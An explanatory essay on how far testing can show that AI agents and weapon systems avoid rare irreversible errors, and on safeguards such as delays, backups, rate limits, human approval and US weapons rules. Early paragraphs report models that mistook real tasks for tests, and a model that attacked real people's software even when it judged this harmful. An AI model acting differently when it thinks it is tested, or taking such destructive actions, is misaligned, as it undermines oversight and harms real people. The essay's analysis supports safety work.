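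The word "test" may also suggest to the agent that the whole job is an exercise. The 7-point effect could then come from a belief that the bucket is disposable or from a belief that nothing is real. A tester can separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with "old", which suggests disuse but not an exercise, and by running both versions on replayed logs that models rarely take for tests.

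Mistaking a real task for a test can also trigger an irreversible action. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's reasoning spontaneously described the task as an alignment test in 26.8% of one set of such tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. If one task in 1,000 were a test of that kind, about 40% of the tasks described this way would be real. A model that takes more risks when it treats a task as a test would then take many of those risks with real users.

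*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines this for the UK's AI Security Institute, after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of the institute's tests. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. As in Anthropic's reruns with Mythos 5, correcting the agent's belief may not be enough to stop the action.

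## How much testing can show, and safeguards that do not depend on it

If a storage agent makes 30,000 decisions in tests without one wrong deletion, that is good evidence that it errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, provided the tests resemble its real work. But at a million decisions a day, that could still mean up to 100 errors a day, and testing long enough to rule out much lower rates soon becomes impractical. Safeguards such as delays, backups and limited permissions have to deal with the errors that testing misses.

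### The rule of three

If a system errs with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same conclusion requires about 47,000 trials.

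The times in this table assume that each trial takes five minutes and that 100 run at once.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 104 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 285 years |

The rule holds only if the trials resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another. If nobody at the test company puts "test" in a bucket's name, 30,000 clean trials there don't show how an agent will behave at a company where many names contain it. Likewise, trials of a radar on a range without fans don't show how it will respond to fans.

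Retraining an agent to remove an error also restarts the count of clean trials, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only a long run without failures gives much confidence that it hasn't.

They also calculate how long a clean record is likely to last. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance of t further trials without a failure, after t₀ clean ones, is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the record has a 50% chance of lasting another t₀ trials. An agent with 30,000 clean tests and a million actions a day would have a 50% chance of making an error in its first 43 minutes, and about a 3% chance of finishing the day without one. Most observers know something about an agent beforehand, but only very strong evidence from other sources would change these estimates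 much.

### A cue in one action out of 100,000

Random tests are especially weak against rare triggers. Suppose a cue is present in one action in 100,000 and always causes an error. The chance that 10,000 random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 = 9.5%

The tests will show no sign of the problem more than nine times in ten. If the system then takes a million actions a day, the cue will appear about ten times a day. It would take 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once in testing.

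A cue that only sometimes causes an error is harder to find. If the agent errs in 8% of the cases where the cue is present, a tester needs about 3.7 million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing one error. A tester who already suspects the cue can put it in every trial and needs only 36. This reduction is the best reason to run paired tests, but it applies only to cues that somebody has thought of.

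A system may also contain many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running time. One such fault would cause about one error a year across 5,000 copies running continuously, and a popular AI agent may have many more copies running.

### The argument from aviation software

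Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Critical systems in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a system. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

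Repairing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns. In the tests of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for one experimental program and estimated that meeting the aviation standard would have required removing 23 bugs, the last of which would have taken about 340,000 years to find.

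A developer's good record is another kind of evidence that might fill the gap. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n successful products out of n, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of failing, even if it is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other.

Mathematical proof is another possible source of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. For example, a proof that a radar reports a helicopter only when an echo meets certain criteria would still be correct if those criteria relied on a spurious feature and a fan's echo also met them.

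Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe two opposite replies from other engineers. Some reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and conclude that regulators were right to certify aircraft software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini answer that neither group can show its preferred practices are safe enough without estimating how often the resulting systems fail. That seems right, though the estimate may be very uncertain.

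A better reply is that computing has become cheap, so testers can simulate far more hours than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but note that the results are then only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that marks the answers. If a simulator never generates the cue, even a billion runs won't show how the system responds to it. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that other writers attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

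By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day would need only 1.3 years if testers could run ten inputs a second. Most irreversible actions are rarer than flight-control calculations, and many don't require aviation's level of reliability. Testing can therefore do more for them than the aviation figures suggest, but it remains a poor way to show that an agent has no rare triggers.

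*Design for Validation* recommends that engineers design a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities they can't measure accurately. For the storage agent, one such quantity is how often it will encounter an unknown trigger. A small program that blocks the deletion of any bucket read in the past year depends only on the access log and a few lines of code, which are much easier to test than a language model.

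### When acting is worth the risk

A system that may be wrong has to weigh two losses. Let L_wrong be the loss from acting when the action is wrong, L_miss the loss from failing to act when it is right, and q the probability that it is right. The expected loss is (1 − q)L_wrong from acting and qL_miss from holding back. Acting is better if the former is smaller, which rearranges to

q > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

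If wrongly deleting a bucket costs $100,000 and keeping an abandoned one costs $100, the agent should delete only if it is more than 99.9% likely that the bucket is abandoned. The same formula gives the much lower 5% threshold for firing Iron Dome interceptors, because there L_wrong is $0.5 million and L_miss is $9.5 million (the harm minus the price of the salvo).

The formula requires the actual probability, but a classifier supplies only its own confidence. The two-class classifier assigned 99.9994% confidence to the outlier at x = 6, which passes the 99.9% threshold, but only 88% to the typical reading at x = 1, which fails. Raising the threshold would exclude more typical readings before it excluded the outlier. Blocking the outlier would require L_wrong to be more than 163,000 times L_miss.

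A designer can allow for this by capping confidence. If u is the probability that a confident answer concerns something outside the system's classes, the answer has at most a 1 − u chance of being right, whatever the classifier reports. If u is 1%, the classifier alone can never justify an action whose threshold is above 99%. To show that u is below 0.1%, someone would have to check 3,000 confident answers from real use and find that all of them concerned known classes. The bucket's threshold would require at least that many.

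### Waiting

Delay helps if new evidence arrives before the harm does. It is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × r × L_wrong > q × h × L_miss

where r is the chance that waiting exposes a wrong action, and h is the added chance that waiting causes the loss from not acting.

Suppose half of a missile battery's alarms are false, waiting ten seconds exposes 40% of the false ones, and the wait lets an extra 20% of real missiles through. In 100 alarms, waiting prevents 20 wrong shots and lets 10 more missiles hit. Waiting is worthwhile if a wrong shot is more than half as bad as a missile strike. The inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that waiting would probably have exposed the mistake. Against rockets that leave the commander only five seconds, the extra share let through may be close to 100%. An enemy who learns of a fixed delay can also plan an attack around it.

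Delaying the storage agent's deletions by a month adds perhaps $10 of storage per bucket. If 1% of its proposed deletions are wrong and the delay exposes 90% of those, it saves $900 per bucket on average. But the delay exposes a mistake only if someone has a reason to notice it. Making the bucket unreadable for the month works better than leaving it readable, because a billing program that reads it daily will fail on the first day and its users will complain. A disaster-recovery copy could still sit unreadable for the whole month without anyone noticing.

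### A second source

A check against different evidence can catch a confident error, but only if the two sources tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs often fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs gets a random half of them wrong but makes no other errors. Each program is then wrong on 0.5% of inputs, and both are wrong together on 0.25%. That is a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if their errors were independent across all inputs.

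Using two versions is still better than using one, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence of some gain in reliability. The example suggests choosing a second source that tends to fail on different inputs from the first. A second language model that reads the same bucket name may well make the same mistake, whereas an access log doesn't depend on the name. Satellites and ground radars were similarly independent of the source of the error in the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

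Requiring two sensors to agree before a battery fires increases the number of missed targets and takes extra equipment and time. If each sensor independently detects 95% of missiles, the battery will fire at about 90% of them.

### Recoverable actions and limits

Making an action recoverable reduces L_wrong, which lowers the threshold for acting. If staff can restore a deleted bucket for $200 instead of losing $100,000, the required probability falls from 99.9% to 67%, so an agent with ordinary judgement can do useful work. The drawbacks are the cost of storage, longer retention of data that its owner may have a duty to erase, and the risk that restoring an old copy overwrites newer work. The agent must also be unable to delete the backups. In the PocketOS case, the same command deleted both the database and its backups.

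Weapons offer fewer such options, but when an interceptor blows up in mid-air, as Iron Dome's did in 2015, only the missile is lost. A crew can also take a reversible step first, such as a radio warning, if there is time to wait for an answer.

A rate limit doesn't prevent the first error, but it can limit how often the error is repeated before someone notices. An agent that misreads a naming convention might delete 200 storage buckets in a minute. With a limit of five an hour and staff who notice the problem within two hours, it would delete at most ten. But the same limit would stretch an ordinary clean-up of 1,000 buckets to more than eight days, and a limit on shots could get people killed when a gun faces dozens of missiles at once.

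Limits on scope also protect against a single disastrous command. An agent without permission to delete can't delete, however strong the cue. Someone else must then do the deleting, so much of the labour that the agent was meant to save remains. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for production databases, where deletions are rare, but not for temporary files.

### Human approval

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated for tool calls. Checking only those 8,000 actions, at 30 seconds each, would take about 67 hours, or a day's work for eight people. Checking every action would take more than a thousand people. Human approval is practical only if the irreversible actions can be reliably separated from the others, and it is often hard to tell from a command's name whether its effects can be undone.

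If ten of the 8,000 requests are wrong, each reviewer sees roughly one bad request in a day of about 1,000. It is hard to stay attentive when bad requests are that rare. Reviewers who catch nine of the ten when fresh might catch five when tired. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically about twice as often as new users. Fatigue could explain this, but experienced users may also have learned which tasks are safe.

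The information shown to the reviewer matters as much as the number of requests. A prompt that reads "Delete test-eu?" gives the reviewer the same spurious cue the agent had. Adding "last read four minutes ago by the billing system" gives the reviewer a reason to refuse. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had little information besides the system's own symbol. Approval takes time, so it is least useful against the fastest attacks.

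### What US rules require for weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both need "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers must analyse unanticipated behaviour and, after a software change, confirm that critical safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. That would help after a discovery like the latrine fan, but each reprogramming restarts the count of trials without a failure.

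The directive sets no number of trials and no permitted error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. One argument for this flexibility is that a weapon that never fires also leads to deaths. But an "acceptable" level means little unless somebody states it as a number and works out how many trials are needed to demonstrate it. The directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which covers accidental lookalikes, but the directive prescribes no specific test for them.

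Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. Weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. Phalanx and Patriot in its automatic mode appear to fit that description. If so, weapons involved in some of the best-documented friendly-fire incidents don't need this review, though they still need testing. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

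The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Writing about the 2012 version, the think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. Britain's equivalent wording is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The US directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it does not cover an AI agent that deletes a military database by mistake.

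These rules may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline.

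The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", where unfamiliar lookalikes tend to appear. Test methods that follow this definition could require more than the 2023 directive does. But the memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

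### What AI developers do

Anthropic uses two of these safeguards. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and the company limited the scope of its internal evaluations by cutting live web access after its models had acted on real websites. Neither safeguard requires the model to recognise its own mistake, unlike the command for abandoning an impossible task, which works only if the model realises that it is stuck.

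Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use", responded with coercive measures against the company in February and March 2026. Developers may therefore have to negotiate with customers over safeguards against irreversible actions, particularly when the customer sees delay as the greater danger.
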